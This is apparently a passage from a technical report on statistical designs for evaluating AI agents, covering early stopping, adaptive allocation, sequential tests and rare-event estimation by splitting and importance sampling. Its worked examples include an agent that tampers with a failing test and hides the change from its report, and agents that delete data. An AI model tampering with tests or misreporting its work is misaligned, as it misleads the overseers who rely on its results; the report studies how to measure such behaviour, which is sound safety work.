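The second term removes the predictor's average error. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a bad predictor, as long as the complete runs are a random sample and the researcher did not train the predictor on them. Its variance is

Var(outcome)/N + Var(outcome − prediction) × (1/n − 1/N)

Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains, and let s be the share of a full run's cost that comes before the stopping point. With the best n, the cost of a given precision relative to full runs is

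( √(R²s) + √((1 − R²)(1 − s)) )²

This is the earlier branching formula with R² in place of r, the share of variance determined by the prefix. Prediction saves money when the early steps account for a larger share of the variance than of the cost, and branching saves money in the opposite case. Prediction in effect gives each prefix less than one continuation on average.

In the three-hour runs described earlier, the first hour took 18% of the spending. If a predictor explained 80% of the variance by then, the researcher could finish only 23% of the runs and save 38% of the money. An R² of 50% would save 12%, and an R² of 18% or less would save nothing. R² can't exceed r, because no predictor can explain more of the variance than the prefix has determined. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question.

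### Stopping runs that look doomed

Many developers want to stop runs that are likely to fail, to save money and to try again. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to estimate the chance of failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. They set the threshold for stopping a run by choosing what share of successful runs they would accept stopping by mistake. With that share set at 5%, the method saved 20.4% of the tokens used by the Qwen3.6-27B agent on 100 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A simpler rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

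That may be a good tradeoff for someone who wants working code, but it biases the measured success rate. The agent's true rate in these tests was 66.6%. The published figures imply the following estimates.

| Successful runs stopped by mistake | All runs stopped | Tokens saved | Success rate if stopped runs count as failures | Success rate if stopped runs are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 63.4% | 73.2% |
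| 10% | 21.8% | 28.0% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| 25% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 82.7% |

Dividing 63.4% by 0.95 roughly recovers the true rate, but only if the monitor wrongly stops the same share of successful runs in the new study. A new prompt could easily change that share. For example, if the prompt makes the agent explore longer before it succeeds, the monitor might wrongly stop 15% of successful runs instead of 5%. The measured success rate would then drop by almost 7 points even if the true rate stayed the same.

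Continuing a random fraction of the flagged runs would remove the bias but use up most of the saving. At the 5% setting, about a quarter of the flagged runs would have succeeded. With outcomes this uncertain, the best plan is to continue about 70% of the flagged runs and apply their success rate to the rest. For a given precision, this saves only about 2% compared with finishing every run. If just 2% of the flagged runs would have succeeded, continuing a fifth of them would be enough and would save about 12%. A stopping rule is therefore useful for measurement only if the runs it stops are almost certain to fail. Khanal and colleagues stopped agents that repeated an identical command three times within six steps. A rule like theirs may come closer to meeting this condition, but it needs the same random check.

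Restarting stopped runs changes what is being measured, because the result then describes the agent together with its monitor. When Wang and colleagues restarted the Qwen agent from scratch at the 25% setting, its success rate barely changed, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When they also offered the agent the code edits from the stopped attempt, the rate rose to 71.8%.

A monitor's accuracy alone does not determine whether restarting helps. Jain and Vedam consider an agent that would succeed half the time if left alone, with a monitor that stops 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p in the remaining budget, restarting changes the success rate by

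0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

This loses 5 points at p = 0 and gains 35 at p = 0.8. In their replays of recorded runs, restarting every 16 calls lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 42.3 points and raised Luna's by 2.3 points, all of which came from one run.

For studies of misbehaviour, the runs that look likely to fail may be the most important to finish. In the earlier example, the agent cheats only when it is stuck on a failing test, so a monitor that stopped every stuck run would reduce the measured rate of cheating from 10% to zero.

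## Adaptive allocation of runs: replays of recorded results

Adaptive allocation keeps every run at full length but gives some tasks more runs than others. On a fixed benchmark this can reduce the error, because results vary a lot between runs on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Most evidence on how well this works comes from replays, in which researchers use a large set of recorded results to simulate what a cheaper design would have estimated.

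### Neyman allocation

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and task i gets n<sub>i</sub> runs. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the standard deviation of one run's outcome on that task, which is √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)) for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p<sub>i</sub>. The estimate is the average of the N task averages, and its variance is

(1/N²) × Σ s<sub>i</sub>² / n<sub>i</sub>

One more run on task i lowers the sum by about s<sub>i</sub>²/n<sub>i</sub>². If this amount is larger for one task than for another, moving a run to the first task reduces the variance. At the best allocation the amount is therefore the same everywhere, which makes n<sub>i</sub> proportional to s<sub>i</sub>. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the same total number of runs, its variance relative to equal allocation is

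(Σ s<sub>i</sub>)² / (N × Σ s<sub>i</sub>²)

If 20 of 100 tasks have a success rate of 0.5 (so s = 0.5) and the other 80 never vary, the ratio is 10² / (100 × 5) = 0.2, so perfect knowledge of s cuts the variance to a fifth. In practice the reduction is slightly smaller, because each of the 80 constant tasks still needs one run to show whether the agent passes or fails it. With 800 runs in total, that leaves 36 runs for each uncertain task instead of 8, and the ratio is 8/36, or 0.22.

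The gain is large only when many tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail, because the standard deviation falls slowly as the success rate moves away from 50%. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. If half the tasks have a success rate of 50% and half have 10%, knowing every task's rate exactly saves only 6% of the runs. Agent benchmarks can have many tasks with near-certain results. In the 128-task coding experiment described earlier, 93 tasks gave the same result in all eight runs.

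When runs on different tasks have different costs, the best n<sub>i</sub> is proportional to s<sub>i</sub>/√c<sub>i</sub>, where c<sub>i</sub> is the cost of a run on task i. If two tasks have the same s<sub>i</sub> but runs on one cost four times as much, that task gets half as many runs.

### Learning the deviations from a pilot

Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, and estimating them uses runs from the same budget. One approach is to give every task a few pilot runs, calculate each task's standard deviation from them, and allocate the remaining runs accordingly. With yes-or-no outcomes, this can easily leave a task with no further runs even though its outcomes vary. For example, a task with a 10% success rate has a 66% chance of failing all of four pilot runs, in which case its estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule gives it no more runs. *When and How to Pilot*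 (2026) describes the same problem in experiments that divide subjects between two conditions.

Noise in the pilot can also make the allocation worse than an equal split, as *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows for two conditions. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, ten per condition, Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. Two agents with success rates anywhere between 15% and 85% have a ratio inside the wider range, and even perfect knowledge of their standard deviations would save less than 3% of the runs. A comparison of two conditions should therefore normally give both the same number of runs. Allocation helps more across tasks, whose standard deviations differ much more.

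Old results can replace some of the pilot. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) recommends using any available experimental data as the first stage, and finds that two or three stages are enough if their sizes grow roughly exponentially. For an agent, the old data could be the previous version's results on the same tasks. If the new version's results vary most on different tasks, the allocation will be inefficient, but it won't bias the estimate as long as the researcher finalizes it before the new runs and gives every task at least one run.

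A cheaper model can serve the same purpose. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a small model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagreed, and sampled more heavily from groups where it expected more variation. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling when scoring 70 questions, and saved 22.9% of the scoring budget on average. The method chooses which questions to score rather than how often to repeat each one. It also depends on the small model being cheap to run, and ten full agent runs per task may be expensive even with a small model.

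### Speculative Evaluation

The largest test of a pilot design for repeated runs comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. Their method works as follows:

1. Before any runs, the researchers choose the number of pilot runs per task, m, and a weight, w, using only the number of tasks and the budget. For 100 tasks and an average of 16 runs per task, m is 6 and w is 0.35.
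2. Every task gets m pilot runs.
3. A Bayesian model estimates each task's variance from its own pilot results and those of all the other tasks.
4. Every task gets one fresh run. Each further run goes to the task where it most reduces the estimated variance of the benchmark score.
5. The final estimate is w times the pilot score plus 1 − w times the score from the second stage, where each score is the average of the task averages.

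Pooling in the third step deals with the clean pilots. The model assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For a task with S successes in m pilot runs, the expected variance of another run is

(a + S)(b + m − S) / ((a + b + m)(a + b + m + 1))

This is never zero. The full method averages it over the values of a and b that are plausible given the whole pilot. Suppose m is 4. If nearly all tasks had four successes or four failures, a and b might both be about 0.25, and a task with two successes would get 2.2 times as many second-stage runs as a task with none. If most tasks had mixed results, a and b might both be about 2. Four failures would then probably be bad luck, and a task with two successes would get only 15% more runs than a task with none.

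The estimate is unbiased because it averages two unbiased scores using a fixed weight, which does not depend on the results. The pilot score is unbiased because every task has the same number of runs. The second-stage score is unbiased whatever the pilot showed, because it uses only fresh runs and includes every task.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 8,712,192 recorded responses: 1,024 from each of six Qwen models to each of 1,418 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The questions made up 18 benchmarks, and 107 of the 108 combinations of model and benchmark had some variation to reduce. The replays treated the recorded success rates as the true ones and simulated 8,192 pilots for each combination and budget. The table gives the average variance as a percentage of the variance under equal allocation.

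| Average runs per task | Perfect knowledge | Each task's own pilot deviation | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.7% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 92.6% | 80.1% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 73.0% |
| 64 | 39.3% | 91.5% | 66.4% |

The reduction with pooling is 12.8% at 8 runs per task and 33.6% at 64, compared with about 60% for perfect knowledge. Equal allocation would need an average of 9.4 runs per task to match pooling at 8, and 107 to match it at 64. Pilot deviations without pooling saved less than 9%, even though the researchers tuned that method on the same data they used to test it.

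In one combination, pooled allocation was up to 2.4% worse than equal allocation. Nearly all tasks in that combination had success rates close to 0 or 1, so knowing every task's success rate exactly would have saved about 23%. But a short pilot could not show which few tasks had results that varied between runs.

These tasks are short questions that a model answers once, with no tools or environment. The mathematics applies to any yes-or-no outcome, but the saving depends on how the success rates are spread, which may differ for agents. The budgets are also larger than is typical for agent studies. A study with three runs per task can use only one or two of them as a pilot, and the trend in the table suggests that it would save well below 12.8%.

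### How many tasks a comparison needs

A more drastic form of allocation gives some tasks no runs at all. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public leaderboard records to see how much of a benchmark is needed to reach the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark. In the main test, that verdict was simply which agent scored higher. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met these conditions:

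- At most 5% of comparisons reached the wrong verdict, in either direction.
- At most 5% reached a verdict before the sample covered each group of tasks, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion.
- At most 25% remained undecided.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 90% |
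| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | more than 95% |

The obstacle was usually undecided comparisons rather than wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the errors were within the limit, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided. The share of tasks required also depends heavily on the conditions set. On SWE-bench Lite, 35% of tasks was enough when the question was whether one agent led by more than 10 points, and 75% was enough for the original question when each group could be one task short of its quota.

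Huang also tried Neyman allocation across the groups, which lowered the requirement on SWE-bench Lite to 75%. That allocation used standard deviations from the completed records, so the result assumes knowledge that a live study would not have. Running the cheapest tasks first worked poorly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the money, but the sample never covered the task groups properly and led to several wrong verdicts.

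Rankings from the full benchmark also depend partly on luck, because a leaderboard entry normally has one result per task. In the repeated sweeps described earlier, the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. When two agents are a point apart on the leaderboard, a partial run that ranks them in the opposite order may therefore be correct.

Developers who test each new version of an agent can use earlier runs to choose a subset of tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped tasks by past outcome and picked those whose recorded runs were most typical of their group. In replays of 31,779 coding runs, 10% of the tasks gave a median error below 5% and cut token costs by about 90%. Random subsets balanced by past outcome had worst-case errors of up to 14% on a typical draw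 and 35% on an unlucky one. But a subset of typical tasks is not a random sample, so the usual standard error does not apply, and a change that affects only unusual tasks could go unnoticed.

### Measuring a rate and hunting for failures

The best allocation depends on the target quantity. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, consider the chance of at least one success in k attempts. With a simple estimator and known success rates, they prove that the best number of runs for a task is proportional to

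√( p(1 − p)<sup>2k−1</sup> )

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. For k = 1 this is Neyman allocation, which favours tasks near 50%. For k = 100 it favours tasks near 0.5% and gives almost nothing to a task at 50%, where a success within 100 attempts is practically certain. The same applies to a rare harmful act that a user can try to provoke many times.

Safety researchers often want instead to find as many serious failures as possible. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model, in 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score from 1 for a simple enquiry to 5 for an irreversible action. The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws one value from every distribution, multiplies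 each by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. The main version also predicts the failure rates of untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

With 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed choice of trials would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed in the records, while equal allocation used 34%. The advantage shrank with larger budgets, partly because fewer recorded failures were left to find.

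The published cost figures imply that about 87% of the adaptive trials failed, compared with about 43% under equal allocation. The 87% mostly reflects how well the method finds failures, so it is not a failure rate. Reweighting can't turn it into a good estimate for all 70 scenarios, because 50 trials leave at least 20 scenarios untested. A study that needs both a failure rate and a collection of failures can split its budget, estimating the rate from a random sample of runs and separately reporting the failures found by adaptive allocation as examples.

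### Biases from adaptive decisions, and their remedies

Adaptive designs base decisions on results, which can bias the analysis even when every individual run is sound. The most familiar mistake is to stop when the result looks good. If a researcher compares two equally good prompts, applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false finding is about 19%. The estimated difference is also exaggerated, because the researcher stopped when the observed difference happened to be large.

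One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Another is to use a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. For example, to test whether an agent's misbehaviour rate exceeds 10%, the researcher can keep a score that starts at 1, doubles after each run with misbehaviour, and is multiplied by 8/9 after each clean run. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check after every run and reject the 10% hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 20%, this takes roughly 70 runs on average. Such a score is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to language model evaluation, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends it to studies that also use earlier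 results to choose the next test case.

A confidence sequence serves the same purpose when the aim is an estimate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of queries is chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every query, and there is a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value. At any given number of runs, its interval is wider than the ordinary one.

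Sequential tests can also save runs when the choice is between two specific rates. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to check whether an agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. The test multiplies likelihood ratios, as in the example above, and has a second threshold for concluding that the agent is fine. With error rates of 5% and 10%, *AgentAssay* puts the average length at 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. The pass rate when the test stops is still a biased estimate, so anyone who also needs the rate should use a confidence sequence or take a fresh sample.

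Averaging adaptively collected data causes a different bias. Suppose a task has a 50% success rate, and a researcher runs it twice, then twice more unless both runs failed. The average success rate over many such studies is 44%, because the extra runs dilute lucky starts but are never added after two failures. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that averages are biased downward under rules that favour whichever option has done well so far. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that stopping on good results, or reporting the option that came out best, pushes the average up, so the net bias can go either way. A search for failures favours scenarios that have failed often so far, so each scenario's measured failure rate tends to be too low, while the failure rate over all trials is too high. Averaging the stages with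 weights fixed in advance, as in Speculative Evaluation, removes the bias if every task gets fresh runs in the second stage.

Results can also depend on which runs finish first. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed after one hour and half fail after three. If a researcher starts 100 runs and counts only those that finish within two hours, the success rate appears to be 100%. Glynn and Heidelberger prove in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* that adding machines does not solve this, because the average of the finished runs converges to the wrong value. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where short outputs finished first and dominated the early batches.

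The simplest remedy is to decide which runs count before they start, and wait for all of them. For this reason, Shen and colleagues give each run a fixed number and never replace a slow run with a faster one on the same task. When waiting for every run would take too long, Glynn and Heidelberger let only a preselected group of machines continue past the deadline. In the example, 50 of the 100 runs have succeeded after two hours. Suppose the researcher picked ten of the 100 at random before the start and now lets those ten finish. None of the ten that are still running will succeed, so the estimate stays at 50 out of 100. The group has to be chosen before the start, because the unfinished runs that end soonest would again be a biased sample.

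In misbehaviour studies, dropping tasks after a clean pilot can miss misbehaviour and bias the estimated rate. If an agent misbehaves in none of eight runs, the true rate on that task could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario that gets few trials because it has not failed yet is unexamined, not verified safe. Suppose the rate is 10% on every task, and the researcher gives each task eight runs, then eight more only if at least one of the first eight showed misbehaviour. Recording zero for the clean tasks and averaging over all tasks gives an expected estimate of 7.8%, while leaving the clean tasks out pushes it above 10%.

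Giving every task at least one fresh run in the second stage fixes this. If that takes too many runs, the researcher can continue a random fifth of the clean tasks and count each one five times in the second-stage average. With either fix, a short pilot can still hardly distinguish between tasks with low misbehaviour rates. Eight runs all come back clean 92% of the time when the rate is 1% and 99% of the time when it is 0.1%.

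### Moving from replays to live runs

A replay returns each recorded result immediately, but a live run can take hours. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested a version of Thompson sampling that waits for each result before choosing the next trial. If each run took three hours, 50 trials would take more than six days, while equal allocation could start them all together and finish in three hours. Running trials in batches reduces the delay, but the replays did not include batching.

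Even a design with a single pilot has to wait for the pilot's slowest run. Shen and colleagues measured this delay with real text generation, but assigned outcomes at random using the recorded success rates. Waiting for the whole pilot increased the total time by 34% at 8 runs per task and 11% at 64. Starting the most likely second-stage runs early reduced these increases to 11% and 7%. At 8 runs per task, equal allocation could still reach the same precision sooner by using a few more runs, but the adaptive method was faster at 16 runs or more. The measurements excluded grading time, and agent runs may vary in length much more than short answers do.

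The model in a recording also never changes. In a live study, the provider may update the model between the pilot and the second stage, or the servers may become busier. An adaptive design gives uncertain tasks most of their runs late, so the mix of old and new conditions in a plain average would differ from task to task. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the model version and including a few runs of every task in each batch, which also helps them detect a change.

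Finally, a replay covers only the tasks in its records. Huang shuffles the order of completed results, so the 15% figure for AppWorld applies to those 585 tasks and 18 agents and may not hold for another benchmark or a new kind of agent.

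## Estimating rare outcomes in stages: tests against known probabilities

Adaptive allocation helps little when an outcome is rare on every task. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 runs. A study with 4,000 runs would find 0.4 cases on average, and two times out of three it would find none. Finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 7.5 in 10,000, while a single case would give an estimate of 2.5 in 10,000. The relative error (the standard error divided by the true rate) is about 1/√0.4, or 158%. Reducing it to 19% would take about 275,000 runs, which would cost $13 million at $48 each.

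Splitting and importance sampling can both do better. Splitting restarts runs from states on the way to the outcome. Importance sampling makes the outcome more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Testing either method requires a probability known from another source, which is hard to get for rare outcomes.

### How splitting works

Splitting extends branching from one branch point to several. Suppose the dangerous outcome is that an agent tampers with a test and hides it. To get there, the agent has to get stuck on a failing test, open the test file, weaken the test and leave the change out of its final report. If each stage has a 10% chance once the agent has reached the previous one, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The procedure is as follows:

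1. Start 1,000 runs from the beginning. When a run gets stuck on the test, save its state and stop it.
2. Draw 1,000 times at random, with replacement, from the saved states. Continue each draw with fresh randomness until the agent opens the test file or no longer can, and save the states that got that far.
3. Do the same for the remaining stages.
4. Multiply the four shares. If 100, 90, 120 and 100 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.12 × 0.1, or 1.08 in 10,000.

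With N runs per stage and stage probabilities p<sub>k</sub>, the squared relative error is about

Σ<sub>k</sub> (1 − p<sub>k</sub>) / (N p<sub>k</sub>)

In this example, the squared relative error is 4 × 0.9/100 = 0.036, so the relative error is 19%, compared with 158% for 4,000 plain runs. Two stages of 1% with 2,000 runs each would give 32%, and eight easier stages would be barely more accurate than four. The 4,000 partial runs could cost as little as 1,000 full ones, plus the cost of restoring states. They will cost more if a run that misses a stage has to continue to its end before the researcher can count it as a miss.

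The 19% is an ideal figure that assumes all the states saved at a stage have the same chance of reaching the next one. In practice their chances will differ, and the 1,000 continuations of each later stage start from only about 100 different states. If 20% of the variance lies between those states, the design effect is 2.8 and the overall relative error rises to roughly 29%. With 100 runs per stage, each later stage would start from about ten states, and even the ideal error would be 64%. Later states may also descend from a few early ones, so the safest way to get an error bar is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

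The method also assumes that every route to the outcome passes through every stage. If 30% of the dangerous runs skip a stage, the estimate converges to 70% of the true rate, no matter how many runs the researcher samples.

### The milestone method against full runs

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias on agents that used a command line and ran Python code. It tested the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed for tasks that a model almost never completes. A person divides the task into subtasks, and the estimate is the product of their success rates. Phuong and colleagues started each subtask from a human-written solution to the previous ones, so every estimate after the first depends on a single prefix that the agent might never have produced. Højmark and colleagues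 instead started from the agent's own successful attempts, as in splitting.

The test used ten tasks whose parts depend on one another, with GPT-4o on most tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on easier ones. Each task had 100 full runs as the reference and 100 attempts per milestone. In one analysis, a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every milestone in the prescribed order. The success rate from full runs fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. One miss in ten is about what chance would produce, because the rate from 100 full runs is also imprecise.

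When only the final answer counted, the full-run rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The milestone estimates were consistently too low because the agents had reached correct answers by routes that the milestones left out. Suppose an agent solves a task by the expected route in 40% of runs and by some other route in 20%. The milestone product converges to 40%, although the true rate is 60%, and extra runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Højmark and colleagues expect a larger bias on more realistic tasks, such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several bugs.

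Underestimating the probability of a dangerous behaviour is worse than overestimating it. Researchers can reduce the risk of underestimating by choosing stages that the outcome logically requires, rather than steps they expect the agent to take. For example, an agent must issue a command that deletes a database in order to delete it, but it need not read the documentation first.

The 100 full runs used as a reference can check only rates of about 1% or more. The experiment therefore supports the product formula for agents at ordinary success rates, when the formula's assumptions hold. It gives no evidence on how errors build up over the stages that a 1-in-10,000 outcome would need.

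### Importance sampling and its weights

In importance sampling, runs stay whole and the researcher changes the model. The changed model, called the proposal, produces the outcome more often. Each case then counts with a weight

w = p(run) / q(run)

where p is the probability of that exact run under the original model and q is its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all cases divided by the number of runs. It is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every run that leads to the outcome.

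In the best case, the proposal makes every version of the outcome more likely by the same factor. If a 1-in-10,000 outcome becomes 1,000 times as likely, it occurs in 10% of runs, and each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000. An estimate from 1,000 runs then has a relative error of 9%.

Uneven amplification can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the outcome has two versions, A and B, each with a true probability of 5 in 100,000. The proposal produces A in half of its runs but B in only one in a million, so A has a weight of 0.0001 and B has a weight of 50. In 999 of every 1,000 studies with 1,000 runs each, B never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate with an apparent relative error of only 3%. In the remaining study, B appears once and the estimate is 500 times too high. The average over all the studies is correct, but someone who can run only one study will probably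 get the low estimate, and the data won't reveal the error because B is missing from it.

The weights themselves can also be wrong. Højmark and colleagues show this for the expert best-of-N method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed for cases where the agent fails even with milestones. At each step, the model writes N continuations, and the program sorts them by probability under the model. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

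In importance sampling terms, this factor takes the place of the weight p/q. At a routine step where nearly every continuation would make progress, the expert changes almost nothing, so the correct weight is close to 1, but the method still multiplies by 1/2. Ten routine steps therefore lower the estimate to 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that would almost never fail at them. In the experiment, the method's estimates were consistently too low and showed little correlation with the rates from full runs, so a researcher could not use them to rank tasks by difficulty.

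### Training a proposal: iterative unalignment

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal. They start with a copy of the model and change its weights over 300 rounds. In each round the current proposal writes 128 texts, and the training step raises

surrogate − λ × penalty

The surrogate should rise as the event becomes more likely. When the event is the appearance of a certain word, the surrogate is that word's average log-probability. The penalty measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and it discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few versions of the event. The program increases λ when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the researchers freeze the proposal, sample new texts and apply the exact weights.

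The tests could include very rare events because they used events whose reference probabilities could be computed. Most of these events were the appearance of a given token in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At every position, the model assigns that token an exact probability of coming next. In any ordinarily sampled text, the sum of these probabilities through the token's first appearance, or over the whole text if it never appears, is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. For the rarest events, the references had relative standard errors of about 1%.

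The tests covered 319 events with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In one set of results, for 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 texts after training to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million texts. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing time than plain sampling.

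However, training takes a fixed amount of compute, which for more common events exceeds the compute saved. The table shows results for events in which three given words appear in order within ten tokens, again for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Texts needed, plain sampling | Texts needed after training | Total computing time, relative to plain sampling |
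|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times as much |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times as much |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 0.7 times as much |
| 1.3 in 1 million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 0.03 times as much |

Plain sampling was therefore still more efficient for this kind of event at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also had nearly ideal surrogates, since a word's probability is an obvious guide to whether it will appear. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the deletion command as the surrogate, but they did not test this. If a surrogate misses one way in which the event can happen, the penalty cannot recover it, and the same problem occurs as in the earlier example with versions A and B.

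They also compared their method with the one that Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which repeatedly makes random changes to texts and favours those with a high score. That method estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events accurately, but it found no events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times as much computing time.

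### Splitting without compulsory stages

Højmark and colleagues recommended weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physical simulation related to splitting, as a possible remedy for the milestone method's bias. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since tested it on text. The program generates a fixed number of partial responses in parallel, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At set checkpoints, it sorts the responses into groups and gives promising groups more copies and others fewer, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

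Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and together carry a weight of 0.01. The program might give them 500 places with a weight of 0.00002 each, and give the other 990 responses the remaining 500 places with a weight of 0.00198 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the outcome. A response from the unpromising group that shows the outcome still counts, and with a large weight. Responses don't have to pass through any particular stage, and the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

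The precision depends on the grouping, though. In the main test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a fixed opening, and the rare outcome was a highly toxic story. About a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000, based on only 13 toxic stories. The table shows, for each grouping, how many plain samples give the same precision as one weighted sample.

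| How the program grouped partial stories | Plain samples per weighted sample |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity so far | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| By toxicity so far | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The toxicity of a half-written story does not predict well how the story will end, so grouping by toxicity alone did worse than not grouping. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true probability, compared with about 240% for plain sampling. The average of 40 repetitions was within 5% of the reference, but it required 40 times as many samples.

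The same samples also remain valid if the definition of the outcome changes, as often happens in studies of misbehaviour when researchers read the transcripts and find cases their definition missed. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event more than six times as common. Estimates from the weighted ensembles grouped partly by internal activity stayed within 3% of the new reference values. Two methods with proposals built for the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

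### Stages from a continuous score

When the outcome is the top end of a scale, the program can set the stages itself. It samples N cases, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and uses the lowest score among these as the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to the kept cases, accepting a change only if it keeps the score above the threshold, until it has N cases again. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. Engineers call this subset simulation, which is closely related to adaptive multilevel splitting.

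*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses staged estimation to find prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first threshold was 878 tokens, the length reached by the longest tenth of 1,000 answers. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each again reached by a tenth of the sample, and 33.5% of the last sample reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number.

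That probability is for an artificial population of prompts. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second, small model. The prompts are odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Swapping the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in use.

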